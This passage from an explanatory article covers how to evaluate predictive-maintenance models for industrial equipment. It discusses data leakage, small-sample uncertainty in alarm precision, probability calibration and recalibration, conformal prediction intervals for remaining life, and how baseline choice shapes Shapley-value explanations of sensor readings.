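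The test should also include the rules that turn scores into alarms. The ByteDance system that Sun and colleagues built warns only when several of the latest scores exceed the cut-off. When they dropped this requirement, recall for remapping failures rose from 42% to 69%, but precision fell from 61% to 29%. If a vendor changes the alarm rules after testing a model, the owner gets a system that the vendor has not tested.

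A detection is useful only if it leaves time to act. ByteDance's operators considered a warning useful up to 48 hours before a failure. The rival neural network that caught 88% of remapping failures gave a median lead time of 2.75 hours, compared with 22 hours for the company's own system. If moving the jobs and inspecting the hardware takes half a day, many of the network's detections come too late. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) scores each warning against a desired lead time, which the user sets according to how long a response takes.

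Average lead times can be misleading because they leave out the failures that the model missed. When Benamirouche and colleagues adjusted their model to each refrigerator, mean lead time fell from 133 to 101 hours, although the model had improved. The extra failures it caught may simply have been ones that showed signs only shortly beforehand. For an owner who needs a day to prepare a shutdown, a more useful measure is the share of all failures that the model predicted at least 24 hours ahead.

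### Keeping the answers out of the test

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches the model during training. Vieira and colleagues describe how this happens with bearings. Laboratories record many vibration signals from each damaged bearing. If some go into training and others into the test, a model can learn to recognise the individual bearing and associate it with its fault, without learning what the fault looks like in other bearings.

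Many studies test a model on signals from the same bearings it was trained on, and this leakage can inflate its accuracy. Vieira and colleagues cite a review which found that 40 of 41 studies using a popular data set from Case Western Reserve University were open to this bias. Another review covered 55 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found only six that split their data rigorously. In several earlier experiments, accuracy dropped from near 100% to around 40–60% when researchers changed how they divided the data. Part of that drop could have occurred because holding out whole bearings leaves fewer to train on. Vieira and colleagues therefore kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test signals. The model still did worse on bearings that were not in its training data, which suggests leakage.

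They argue that the split between training and test data should match how the plant will use the model. If a vendor trained the model on other owners' compressors, the test should use machines that were left out of training entirely. If the model will learn from the ten compressors' own history, the test should use later data from those machines. A random split is wrong in both cases. Neighbouring 60-minute windows from the Qatari pump share 59 minutes of data, so a random split would put near-copies in both the training and test sets.

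Published studies differ in how they separate training data from test data. Sun and colleagues trained on the earliest 60% of their study period, tuned on the next 20% and tested on the last 20%. Sánchez and colleagues describe training on the first 85% of every engine's life and holding back the rest, which separates the data by time but not by machine.

Information from the test data can also leak in through the settings. Benamirouche and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each test refrigerator to detect many failures with few false alerts. They also adjusted the model with data from the refrigerators they then scored it on, and they don't mention holding back a later period. The 54 detections out of 59 are therefore probably too favourable. The unadjusted model's 36 detections are a better guide to performance on a new machine, though they too depend on thresholds fitted to the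 test machines. The simulation also makes prediction easier than in a plant, because every simulated failure starts with gradual degradation, whereas a real part may break without it.

### Early symptoms in airliners

Faults in real service are harder to predict. In *Pneuma*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled sensor records from 71,451 airline flights by four types of Airbus and Boeing aircraft. The records cover the bleed air system, which supplies compressed air at a controlled pressure and temperature. Using maintenance logs, they marked the 100 flights before each confirmed fault as warning flights. They counted a flight as normal only if it was at least 500 flights before any fault and at least 50 flights after one.

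To compare models, Lin and colleagues rank the test flights from most to least suspicious and go down the list until they have found 10% of the warning flights. They then measure precision, the share of flights checked so far that are warning flights. Averaged over nine combinations of aircraft and fault, the best classifier reached 60%, and the best detector trained only on normal flights reached 23%. Warning flights make up about 18% of an average subset, so that detector was only slightly better than picking flights at random. Lin and colleagues attribute the poor results to early symptoms that are weak and overlap with ordinary variation between flights.

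Even the 60% would be lower in an airline's daily work. For air-duct leaks on the Airbus A320, the best classifier's precision was 65.5%, in data where one flight in six was a warning flight. If only 2% of flights preceded such a leak, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 16%. In daily use, the model would also have to score flights that took place between 500 and 100 flights before a fault, which the benchmark leaves out because their condition is uncertain.

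The benchmark also counts flights rather than faults. A model could find 10% of the warning flights by flagging every flight before one fault in ten and none before the others. Lin and colleagues split each fault's flights chronologically, using the first 70% for training and the last 10% for testing. A model may therefore have trained on earlier flights by the same aircraft leading up to the same fault. The test flights are also the closest to the fault, when symptoms tend to be strongest. To estimate how well a model would predict next year's faults, an airline would have to test it on faults that were kept out of the training data entirely.

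The results also show that a model can do well on one machine and poorly on a similar one. A classifier called MambaSL had 100% precision for a sensing-line fault on the A320, but only 11% for the same kind of fault on the closely related A321, slightly worse than random picking. An owner should therefore ask for results from the same type of compressor, in similar service and with the same kinds of failure.

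### How little one site can prove

Suppose the owner relies only on local evidence. Ten compressors running for a year give 520 machine-weeks and, at the invented rates, about 13 alarms. If two of them are right, the measured precision is 15%. The 95% interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with that count, runs from 1.9% to 45.5%. The 22.2% threshold is well inside that range, so the owner can't tell from a year of records whether to stop a compressor for an alarm.

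Collecting alarms for more years narrows the interval slowly. It would take about 400 alarms to narrow it to 3.8 percentage points either side of 18.4%, just enough to separate it from 22.2%. At 13 alarms a year, that would take about 30 years, and by then the owner will have replaced the model and probably the compressors. Even with 400 alarms, chance variation could hide the difference. The owner would need about 900 alarms for an 80% probability of detecting it with a standard statistical test.

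The same calculation applied to real results shows how much depends on the number of alerts:

| Record | Right alarms | 95% interval for precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ten compressors, one year (invented) | 2 of 13 | 1.9% to 45.5% |
| Ten compressors, ten years (invented) | 23 of 127 | 12% to 26% |
| Sun and colleagues, test on uncorrected memory errors | 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |
| Sun and colleagues, one month of live use | 40 of 50 | 66% to 90% |

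Sun and colleagues report a precision of 66.7% for the test on memory errors. Their published rates imply that this figure is based on three alerts and six faulty cases. The live result is much more reliable because it is based on 50 alerts.

Recall is even harder to check locally, because the ten compressors have only two or three failures a year. If the model predicted all three failures in one year, its true recall could still be as low as 29%. The false-positive rate is easier to check because there are many healthy weeks. Ten false alarms in a year would put it between roughly 0.9% and 3.5%. If the owner takes the base rate from old maintenance logs and the recall from a larger fleet, that range corresponds to a precision between about 11% and 33%. This is a better estimate than one calculated directly from the site's 13 alarms, but it still doesn't settle whether an alarm justifies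 a shutdown.

These intervals assume that each alarm is a separate piece of evidence. Alghtus and colleagues calculated theirs by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly redrawing the test cases at random and recalculating the result. When windows overlap, an analyst should redraw whole episodes or machines, because hundreds of windows from one episode contain little more information than a few. Otherwise the interval will be far too narrow.

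Pooling records from several sites gives more alarms to work with. Thirty-two sites like the invented one would produce about 400 in a year. But a pooled precision of 18% could combine sites at 5% with sites at 40%, so it may not describe the operator's own site. Precision also rises with the base rate of failures, so a site that runs its compressors hard will have higher precision than one that runs them gently, even if the model is equally good at both. It is safer to pool recall and the false-positive rate, check how much they vary between sites, and then use them with the local base rate to calculate precision.

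The vendor usually holds the pooled data and has a reason to present the most favorable results. An owner can ask for results from every site that installed the model, including those that later switched it off, and for the number of machines and failures at each. If the vendor will give only a fleet-wide average, the owner should treat it as an optimistic estimate of the model's performance.

### When a stop hides the outcome

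All these counts assume that someone knows whether a failure would have followed an alarm, but once operators act on alarms, often nobody knows. If the operator stops a compressor at each of the year's 13 alarms, the log will contain 13 stops and no failures after an alarm. This log is consistent with both a vendor's claim of 13 prevented breakdowns and a sceptic's claim of 13 false alarms. Retraining the model on it can also do harm. If the developer labels those weeks as healthy because no failure came, the model will learn to ignore the patterns that precede failures.

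If operators sometimes keep a machine running after an alarm, they can check some of the model's alarms, but the sample is biased. They tend to keep it running when something reassures them, perhaps a recent repair that no sensor registered. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines the same problem in medicine, where doctors learn whether a patient had a heart problem only if they test for it. In its simulation, 70% of the cases did not show up in the heart recording that the model used. The more doctors relied on other signs of illness to choose whom to test, the more often the patients they tested despite a low-risk recording were ill. The model learned this misleading link between low-risk recordings and illness, and ranked the untested patients wrongly.

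Statistical weighting, which gives more influence to the kinds of case that rarely get tested, corrected the error only when the weights used the true chances of being tested, which took into account signs that the model never received. Weights based on the model's own inputs failed. At a plant, operators should therefore write down why they stopped a machine or kept it running, since an analyst can't reconstruct those reasons from the sensor data later.

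A strip-down, in which the crew takes the stopped compressor apart and records what it finds, gives more direct evidence. The crew may find a cracked valve plate, which supports the alarm, or a machine in perfect order, which counts against it, but most findings fall somewhere in between. Worn parts can run for months, and the crew can't tell from an inspection whether the compressor would have failed within seven days. Strip-downs will therefore tend to make precision look higher than it is, though a crew can also miss a fault that shows only under load.

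Crews can mistake ordinary wear for proof that an alarm was right, and a comparison group reduces this error. Suppose, with invented figures, that they find significant wear in eight of 13 compressors opened after an alarm and in seven of 13 opened for routine overhaul. The wear would then be weak evidence that the alarms were right. The owner should decide in advance what counts as a failing part and, where possible, have the parts judged by someone who doesn't know whether there was an alarm.

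A silent trial provides evidence that a strip-down can't. The model runs on live data, and a computer records each alarm and its time without showing it to the operators. They run the compressors as usual, with the same inspections and safety trips. At the end, the owner compares the recorded alarms with the actual failures. Some outcomes will still be missing because crews will stop machines for other reasons, but none of those stops will be due to the model's alarms.

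A silent trial allows failures that the alarms could have prevented. At the invented model's precision of 18.4%, running on after an alarm costs €184,000 on average and stopping costs €218,000, so the owner loses nothing by waiting. If precision were 60%, each ignored alarm would cost €340,000 more than a stop. The better the model is, the more the trial costs. Where a failure could injure someone, the owner shouldn't withhold the alarms, and strip-downs after each stop are a better source of evidence.

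A silent trial on the ten compressors would still yield only 13 alarms a year. Running the model on archived data is quicker, but the archive must include readings from every sensor the model needs, and the vendor must never have used those data for training. Ten years of records would give about 127 alarms within days, and nobody could have acted on them at the time.

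## Checking that a stated probability means what it says

Suppose the vendor of the hypothetical compressor model replaces its plain alarm with the probability that each machine will fail within seven days. An operator could compare that probability with the 22.2% stopping threshold, but only if the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 30% of the machine-weeks given a 30% probability of failure end in one.

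In symbols, let P be the displayed probability, and let Y be 1 if a failure follows within the horizon and 0 if not. By the definition in *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers*, a model is perfectly calibrated if

E(Y | P = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1

The left-hand side is the average of Y over all cases with the same displayed probability, which is the share of those cases that failed. No plant has enough records to check every value of p, so analysts group cases with similar probabilities and compare each group's average displayed probability with its observed failure rate.

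### A good ranking with the wrong numbers

Suppose three compressors have true failure probabilities of 5%, 15% and 40%. A model that displays 50%, 70% and 90% ranks them correctly, so an operator with one inspection crew could use it to decide where to send the crew first. But an operator who compared those figures with the 22.2% shutdown threshold would stop all three, although only the third is likely enough to fail to justify stopping it. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it can't reveal this error. If an average of 0.5% of compressors fail each week, a program that displays 0.5% for every compressor every week is calibrated but doesn't distinguish machines that are likely to fail from those that aren't.

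Models that rank machines about equally well can give different probabilities. Yardimci and Cavus (2025), in *Rashomon perspective for measuring uncertainty in the survival predictive maintenance models*, trained 19 survival models on four sets of simulated engine records from NASA. A survival model estimates the probability that an engine will still be running after a given number of cycles, and it can learn from engines that hadn't failed when the record ended. They scored each model by its concordance index, the share of engine pairs that the model puts in the right order of failure, and kept every model that scored within 0.05 of the best.

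Between four and eight models qualified on each data set. At 250 cycles, their survival probabilities were less than 5 percentage points apart on FD001 but more than 15 points apart on FD002. If two models differ by 15 points, at least one of them is wrong by 7.5 points or more. An error that large could easily put a compressor's estimated survival probability on the wrong side of the stopping threshold.

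An owner can ask a vendor for the outputs of several equally good models, and has reason to doubt the stated probability if they disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence that the probability is right, because models trained on the same records can share the same error. Yardimci and Cavus sometimes call the range of outputs a confidence interval, but the chance that it contains the true probability is unknown.

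### Why a small average error can hide a large one

A reliability diagram plots the observed failure rate for each group of predictions against the group's average displayed probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The model overstates the risk where points fall below the diagonal and understates it where they fall above.

The table gives invented numbers for such a diagram of the new compressor display. They match the earlier record, in which 45 of 244 alarms over 10,000 machine-weeks were right.

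| Displayed probability (invented) | Machine-weeks | Failures implied by the display | Failures observed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 9,756 | 4.9 | 5 | 0.05% |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 27 | 13.5% |
| 90% | 44 | 39.6 | 18 | 41% |
| Total | 10,000 | 124.5 | 50 | 0.5% |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, summarises the diagram in one number. For each group, an analyst takes the gap between the displayed and observed rates, ignoring its sign, and weights it by the group's share of all cases. Here the sum is

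0.9756 × 0.00001 + 0.02 × 0.265 + 0.0044 × 0.491 = 0.0075

In the 244 weeks when the displayed probability is high, its average error is 31 percentage points. The overall average is only 0.75 points because 98% of the weight falls on weeks when the displayed probability is close to zero and nobody is considering a shutdown.

Most of the harm comes from the 200 weeks at 40%, when the operator sees a figure well above the threshold and stops the compressor. At the observed rate of 13.5%, stopping costs €213,500 on average, while keeping it running costs €135,000. Stopping at both 40% and 90% means stopping for all 244 alarms, which loses about €430,000 a year, as before. If the display showed 13.5% and 41% instead, the model's ranking of the machines would be the same, but the operator would stop only at the higher figure, and the owner would save about €385,000 a year compared with having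 no model.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the displayed probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a failure and 0 for a healthy week. Lower scores are better. After a display of 90%, a failure contributes (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, and a healthy week contributes 0.81. The compressor model scores 0.0064, which is worse than the 0.0050 it would score by displaying 0.5% every week. If each displayed probability were replaced with the failure rate observed after it, the model would score 0.0039.

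A Brier score is hard to interpret until it is compared with the score of a forecast that always gives the base rate of failure. Expected calibration error (ECE) needs a different check, because that constant forecast has an ECE of zero but can't help operators choose which machine to stop.

Wide probability groups can also hide errors near the stopping threshold. Many analysts use ten groups of equal width, from 0–10% up to 90–100%. If a failure costs €5 million, the threshold in the invented example is 4.1%, which lies inside the lowest group. A diagram with those groups can't show whether cases with a displayed probability of 6% end in failure 6% of the time or only 1%. An owner should ask for narrower groups around the threshold, with the number of cases and failures in each.

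The quickest check is to add up all the displayed probabilities and compare the total with the number of failures observed. For the compressors, the total is about 124 expected failures, against 50 observed. This check can miss errors that cancel out, but it detects probabilities that are too high throughout.

### Correcting for rebalanced training data

When a model's probabilities are too high throughout, the cause is often the way developers handled rare failures. To keep the model from predicting "healthy" every time, developers often discard healthy cases, copy failures or give them more weight until both classes count equally. The model's probabilities then fit data in which half the weeks end in a failure, rather than the plant, where failures are rare.

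If rebalancing changed only the proportion of failures, the correction is simple when written in odds, the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure:

corrected odds = displayed odds × (odds of failure at the plant ÷ odds of failure in the training data)

The odds of compressor failure are 1/199 at the plant but 1 in the rebalanced data, so the displayed odds have to be divided by 199. A displayed 90% is odds of 9, which become 9/199, or about 0.045. Converted back to a probability, that is 9/208, or a 4.3% chance of failure.

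| Displayed by a model trained on equal classes | Corrected for a base rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 4.3% |
| 98% | 20% |
| 99% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 83% |

The 22.2% threshold corresponds to a displayed figure between 98% and 99%. An operator who sees only whole percentages would have to keep the machine running at 98% and stop it at 99%, which few people would do unprompted. The vendor should correct the figure before displaying it. The owner should ask what share of the training cases were failures and whether anyone has already corrected the output, because correcting it twice would make every machine look safe.

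The same formula adapts a model to a site with a different failure rate. It works only if the model was calibrated on its training data and failures at the site produce the same kinds of readings as failures in those data. A compressor in a dusty quarry may fail more often and in different ways, and the formula corrects only for the difference in frequency.

Dale Luche, Goussain and de Freitas (2026), in *Robust Baselines and Probability Calibration for TPM-Oriented Predictive Maintenance*, measured the effect of rebalancing training data. They used AI4I 2020, a synthetic data set of 10,000 observations of torque, speed, temperature and tool wear, in which about 3.4% of cases are failures. They trained a random forest and a small neural network, then trained the same network again with SMOTE, a method that creates artificial failure cases by interpolating between existing ones. They added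 the artificial cases only to the training data and tested each model on data not used for its training or tuning.

The table shows their averages over ten test sets. Average precision summarises how well a model ranks failures ahead of healthy cases. The last row is a calculation for comparison, not one of their results.

| Model | Average precision | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.707 | 0.034 | 0.058 |
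| Network | 0.747 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| Network with SMOTE | 0.730 | 0.033 | 0.042 |
| 3.4% displayed for every case | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0 |

SMOTE barely changed the network's ranking but doubled its Brier score and quadrupled its ECE. The increase in ECE was larger when Dale Luche and colleagues pooled the ten test sets, from 0.003 to 0.040. With the usual cut-off of 50%, SMOTE raised the share of failures the network caught from 53% to 83% but lowered its precision from 80% to 43%. At those rates, false alarms would rise from about 45 to about 370.

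Since the ranking hardly changed, the developers could probably have caught about as many failures by lowering the cut-off on the original network. That would also have caused more false alarms, but the displayed probabilities would have kept their meaning. The odds formula would probably remove much of the inflation in the SMOTE network's probabilities, but perhaps not all of it, because artificial failures change what failures look like in the training data as well as how often they occur.

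Dale Luche and colleagues conclude that the random forest offers the best balance of ranking and calibration, although it has the worst ECE of the three. They cite the reliability diagram for the pooled data, where the forest's points lie closest to the diagonal. Both findings can be true because a point on the diagram looks the same whether it represents ten cases or 9,000, while ECE gives nearly all the weight to the low-probability groups, which contain most of the cases. The forest's probabilities may be several percentage points too high for healthy machines and about right for the few in danger. An owner would need to know how many cases each high-probability point represents to judge whether it lies close to the diagonal by chance.

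The forest's Brier score is also no better than that of a constant forecast. The forest ranks failures far better than a constant could, so its probabilities must be miscalibrated enough to cancel that advantage. The study didn't test whether recalibrating them would restore the advantage.

### Recalibration and the failures it needs

Recalibration leaves the model alone and converts its displayed probabilities into better ones. It requires cases that the developer didn't use for training.

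Logistic recalibration, or Platt scaling, multiplies the natural logarithm of the odds by a number A, adds a number B and converts the result back to a probability. An analyst chooses A and B so that the new probabilities fit the held-out outcomes. The correction for rebalanced data is the special case in which A is 1 and B is −5.29, the natural logarithm of 1/199. An A below 1 pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle.

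Temperature scaling, a simpler method, uses only A. It never changes a displayed 50%, so it can't correct a compressor model that displays 50% when the probability should be 0.5%.

Isotonic recalibration sorts the held-out cases by displayed probability and fits the observed failure rates as closely as possible with a curve that never goes down. Suppose three groups of equal size have displayed probabilities of 20%, 30% and 40% and observed failure rates of 12%, 18% and 14%. The observed rate falls from the second group to the third, so the method merges those two and assigns 16% to both. Because the method doesn't assume a particular formula, it can correct any distortion that preserves the ranking, but it has to estimate every step of the curve from the data.

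No fixed number of failures is enough to recalibrate every model, but 50 to 100 is a sensible minimum. Suppose only the overall level is wrong, so multiplying the odds by a single number would correct it. At best, ten failures determine that multiplier to within a factor of about 1.9 either way, 50 failures to within 1.3 and 100 to within 1.2. With 50 failures, the true probability could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 27% when the recalibrated model gives 22%. Platt scaling needs more failures for the same precision because it also has to estimate the slope, A.

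Isotonic recalibration needs several times as many failures. Estimating one step of the curve near 22% to within 5 percentage points takes about 265 cases, including 59 failures, and each of the other steps needs its own failures. With only a handful of failures, the method can produce absurdly certain predictions. For example, if the two held-out cases with the highest displayed probabilities both failed, it will assign 100% to every later case with a displayed probability that high.

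The ten invented compressors fail about 2.6 times a year in total, so they would take 19 years to produce 50 failures. It is more practical to recalibrate on the vendor's whole fleet, then use the odds formula to adjust the probabilities for the local base rate. That base rate is uncertain, so the operator should still treat a probability close to the threshold as inconclusive.

### When understating a risk costs more than overstating it

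ECE treats overstating a risk by 10 points the same as understating it by 10 points. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* weights the two errors separately. In its example of a cancer test, ten patients in 100 have an average displayed risk of 45%, but 60% of them have cancer. Other groups have displayed risks that are 5 to 10 points too high. ECE is 0.0675, and the ten patients account for 22% of it. If understating counts five times as much as overstating, the total rises to 0.1275 and the ten patients account for 59% of it.

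The paper compares recalibration methods under that five-to-one weighting on five public data sets about medicine, banking and telephone customers. With decision trees, ordinary isotonic recalibration did worse than no recalibration on all five. With random forests, it improved results on three and made them worse on two.

Decision trees tend to fit their training data too closely, and the setup suggests that the isotonic curve was learned from the same data as the tree. If so, the result is mainly a warning against reusing training data for recalibration. None of the five data sets is industrial, so the result doesn't show how isotonic recalibration would perform on machine failures.

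The paper also proposes MetaCal, which trains 100 models on random redraws of the training data and collects their probabilities for each case. At the five-to-one cost ratio, it selects the probability about five-sixths of the way up the sorted list and trains a final model to reproduce it. MetaCal had a lower cost than no recalibration on all five data sets with decision trees and on four with random forests. With random forests on the fifth data set, which covered credit-card defaults, it doubled the cost.

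If a vendor raises the displayed probabilities because missed failures are expensive, it could do harm at a plant with a stopping threshold. The 22.2% threshold already accounts for a missed failure costing the owner more than a false alarm, so the operator would count the same cost twice and stop the equipment too often. Raising the probabilities makes more sense where people read them without a threshold, but the vendor should say that they are deliberately high.

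### Checking the range around a remaining life

For remaining useful life, operators should check the predicted range. Its coverage is the share of cases in which the true remaining life falls inside it, so a 90% interval should have a coverage of 90%. The interval also has to be narrow enough for planning, since one from zero to 50 years would contain almost every compressor's remaining life.

Mei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests*, give an extreme example using fault types instead of lifetimes. They trained five networks to sort bearings into one healthy and three faulty states, then tested them on bearings from a different laboratory. Accuracy was only 24% to 36%, compared with about 25% for guessing. They then had each network output a set of possible states that should contain the true one at least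 90% of the time. They report that the sets met this target, but the sets averaged 3.0 to 3.8 of the four states.

Mei and colleagues also claim that their method limits false alarms to 10%. But the method reports a fault whenever its set of possible states includes a faulty one, even if the set also includes "healthy". Sets of that size nearly always include a faulty state, so the method would flag most healthy bearings.

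They built the sets with conformal prediction, which can put a range around the output of any black-box model. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, explain the common version, split conformal prediction. Suppose an owner has 19 run-to-failure histories of similar compressors that the developer didn't use for training, and wants 90% intervals:

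1. Pick one moment in each of the 19 histories and let the model predict the remaining life from there.
2. Calculate the absolute error of each prediction, the number of days between the predicted and the actual life.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. Multiply 19 + 1 by 0.9, rounding up if necessary, which gives 18, and take the 18th error in the list.
4. For a new compressor, subtract that error from the prediction to get the lower limit and add it to get the upper limit.

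If the 18th-smallest error is nine days, again an invented figure, a prediction of 30 days becomes a range of 21 to 39 days. The method doesn't require knowing how the model works. If the new compressor is like the other 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the 18 smallest is 18/20, or 90%. With fewer than nine histories, the method can't produce a finite 90% interval.

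An operator usually cares more about a compressor that fails early than about one that lasts longer than predicted. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses a one-sided error that counts every underestimate as zero. If the 18th smallest of these errors were seven days, an operator given a prediction of 30 days could plan on at least 23.

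The 90% is also only an average across all cases. For example, the intervals could cover 98% of compressors under light load but 82% of those under heavy load. Calibrating each operating regime separately would fix this, but would leave only nine or ten histories per regime.

#### When past and future cases differ

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the past and future cases is equally likely. Knowing which compressor is new must not help anyone guess the size of its error. Industrial machines violate this condition in several ways.

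Successive readings from one machine aren't independent cases because wear links them, and a prediction made late in the machine's life may have a very different error from one made early. Picking one random moment from each machine's history, as Tabbara and colleagues do with simulated runs, avoids counting one machine many times, but it assumes that new predictions will come from a similar mix of machine ages.

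Repairs create machines unlike those in the old histories. A compressor with a new rotor in a worn housing may age differently from both a new machine and an old one. The histories are also a biased sample, because crews repair most machines before they fail. The machines that did run to failure may be the ones whose faults gave little warning.

Drift, such as a sensor slowly losing accuracy or a change in the gas, can make every later error larger than the calibration errors. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge this problem in control systems, where a controller that uses the new limits reaches different states from the controller that produced the calibration data. At a plant, an operator who sees a prediction of short remaining life may reduce the load, and the compressor then lasts longer than predicted.

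#### What 19 histories can guarantee

Even if the machines are exchangeable, the 90% is an average over all the sets of 19 histories the owner might have collected. The owner has only one set, and if the prediction errors in it happen to be small, every interval built from them will be too narrow.

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues show that the true coverage varies from one calibration set to another according to a beta distribution, a standard distribution for proportions. With 19 histories and a 90% target, the distribution is Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 90%. But there is an 8.3% chance that true coverage is below 80% and a 20% chance that it is below 85%. With coverage below 80%, more than one compressor in five would fall outside a range that should have excluded only one in ten.

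Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues observed the same effect with images of colon tissue (*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, 2025). When they calibrated on ten images with a 90% target, 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. With 200 images, the shortfall disappeared. They point out that the usual guarantee applies to someone who collects a new calibration set before each use, whereas a hospital calibrates once and uses the result on many patients. A plant would also calibrate once and reuse the result across its compressors.

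Using the largest of the 19 errors instead of the second largest widens the interval and lowers the chance that coverage is below 80% from 8.3% to 1.4%. To be 90% sure of at least 90% coverage, the owner would need 22 histories and would have to use the largest error. One unusual compressor could then make every interval too wide to use for planning.

#### Three aircraft compressors

Zhang, Prakash and Tang (2026), in *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions*, found only 18 complete service lives of air compressors in airline records. They trained a model on two compressors from one aircraft and tested it on three others. The model uses Gaussian process regression, which outputs a range with each prediction but doesn't have the same guarantee as conformal prediction.

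The 95% intervals contained the true value in 93.2%, 97.1% and 94.8% of the time windows for the three compressors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model's uncertainty is accurate and that planners can schedule removals by the lower end of the interval. This is encouraging, especially since two of the compressors lasted far longer than those in the training data. But each percentage comes from many related windows on a single machine, so the evidence is limited to three compressors. The misses may also have been clustered. On the compressor that lasted 11,300 flight hours, the 5.2% of windows where the interval missed correspond to roughly 590 hours, and an operator would want to know whether those hours came in mid-life or just before the end of the compressor's life.

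The model predicts the share of each compressor's life that is left. The researchers converted that share to hours using the compressor's actual lifespan, which an operator can't know in advance. For the compressor with 93.2% coverage, the total life estimated from early data was 21% too high, and an interval in hours would have to account for that error too. The records also end with planned removals, so "end of life" partly reflects when the airline chose to act.

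Zhang and colleagues also trained their model on 17 compressors and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for all 18. The average error ranged from 46 to 1,283 flight hours, depending on the compressor. Three of the four compressors with the largest errors had shown an unusually erratic trend early in life. The researchers suggest checking the first 20% of a compressor's data for such a trend, so that an operator would know to distrust the forecast long before the compressor is due for removal.

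## How explanations of sensor models are computed

Suppose the model gives one of the invented compressors a 50% chance of failing within seven days. The operator will want to know which readings led to that prediction, because a technician might respond to high vibration by checking the bearings and to high temperature by checking the cooler. An attribution divides the model's output among its inputs. Most attributions in this field are based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Cummins and colleagues surveyed 102 papers on explainable predictive maintenance and found that SHAP, a way of estimating Shapley values, was by far the most common method.

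### A Shapley calculation with two sensors

In this example, the model reads only vibration and temperature, and both are high. The calculation uses the model's output for four combinations of readings, with each reading either kept as observed or replaced by a normal value. The figures are invented.

| Readings given to the model (invented) | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Both normal | 0.02 |
| Vibration as observed, temperature normal | 0.10 |
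| Temperature as observed, vibration normal | 0.06 |
| Both as observed | 0.50 |

Together the two readings raise the risk by 0.48. How much of that vibration adds depends on which reading changes first. Starting from normal, vibration adds 0.08. If the temperature is already high, vibration adds 0.44. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

vibration: (0.08 + 0.44) ÷ 2 = 0.26

temperature: (0.04 + 0.40) ÷ 2 = 0.22

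The two shares add up to 0.48, the whole rise. But an operator who sees only the shares could easily misread them. Adding vibration's 0.26 to the starting risk of 0.02 gives 28%, above the 22.2% stopping threshold, yet the model predicts only a 10% risk for a compressor with high vibration alone. This is because 0.36 of the 0.48 appears only when both readings are high, and the formula splits that part equally between them.

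With N sensors, the Shapley value of sensor i is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! ÷ N!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here S is any group of the other sensors, |S| is the number of sensors in it, and v(S) is the model's output when only that group has its observed readings. The sum runs over every possible S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings in which exactly the sensors in S come before i.

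Mathematicians have proved that only the Shapley formula meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, sensors that always contribute equally get equal shares, a sensor that never changes the output gets nothing, and the shares for two models added together are the sums of their separate shares. Vendors sometimes cite this proof as a guarantee. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that it guarantees very little here, because someone must first decide what the model's output is when a reading is "missing". There are many ways to do this, and they give very different results.

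### Choosing what counts as normal

The normal values in the first table came from all the compressor's healthy running, much of it at part load. But the alarm came at full load, when even a healthy compressor vibrates more. If the normal values come from healthy running at full load instead, the same model gives these invented outputs:

| Readings given to the model (invented) | Predicted risk |
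|---|---|
| Both normal for full load | 0.04 |
| Vibration as observed, temperature normal | 0.08 |
| Temperature as observed, vibration normal | 0.40 |
| Both as observed | 0.50 |

Vibration now gets (0.04 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.07 and temperature gets (0.36 + 0.42) ÷ 2 = 0.39. The alarm and the model have not changed, but most of the attribution has moved to temperature, so the technician would check the cooler first.

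Both calculations were done correctly, but they use different baselines, the sets of values that count as normal. The first compares the compressor with its usual running and the second with healthy running at full load. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that this dependence on the baseline is a failure only if people don't state which baseline they used, or if they present the result as the one true answer. The paper cites an experiment in which, for most inputs, switching from a baseline of zeros to a baseline of averages changed whether the input appeared to have raised or lowered the output.

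A baseline of zeros is a poor choice for machinery. Zero vibration describes a compressor that is switched off, and zero degrees is a different temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Averages are better, but they can hide a fault. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that under a baseline of averages, an input at its average value gets an attribution of zero. A compressor that vibrates at its year-round average while idling may well have a problem, but its vibration would get an attribution of zero.

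The most useful baseline for finding a fault is usually healthy operation at the same load and in similar weather. The vendor should display the baseline beside the attribution, as *OperatorSHAP* (2026) recommends for models of physical data.

### When sensors move together

On a compressor, pressure, temperature and motor current rise and fall together. If the calculation keeps the observed pressure but substitutes a normal current, it may give the model a combination that no compressor has ever produced. The model's output for that combination is unreliable, but the calculation still uses it to compute the attribution.

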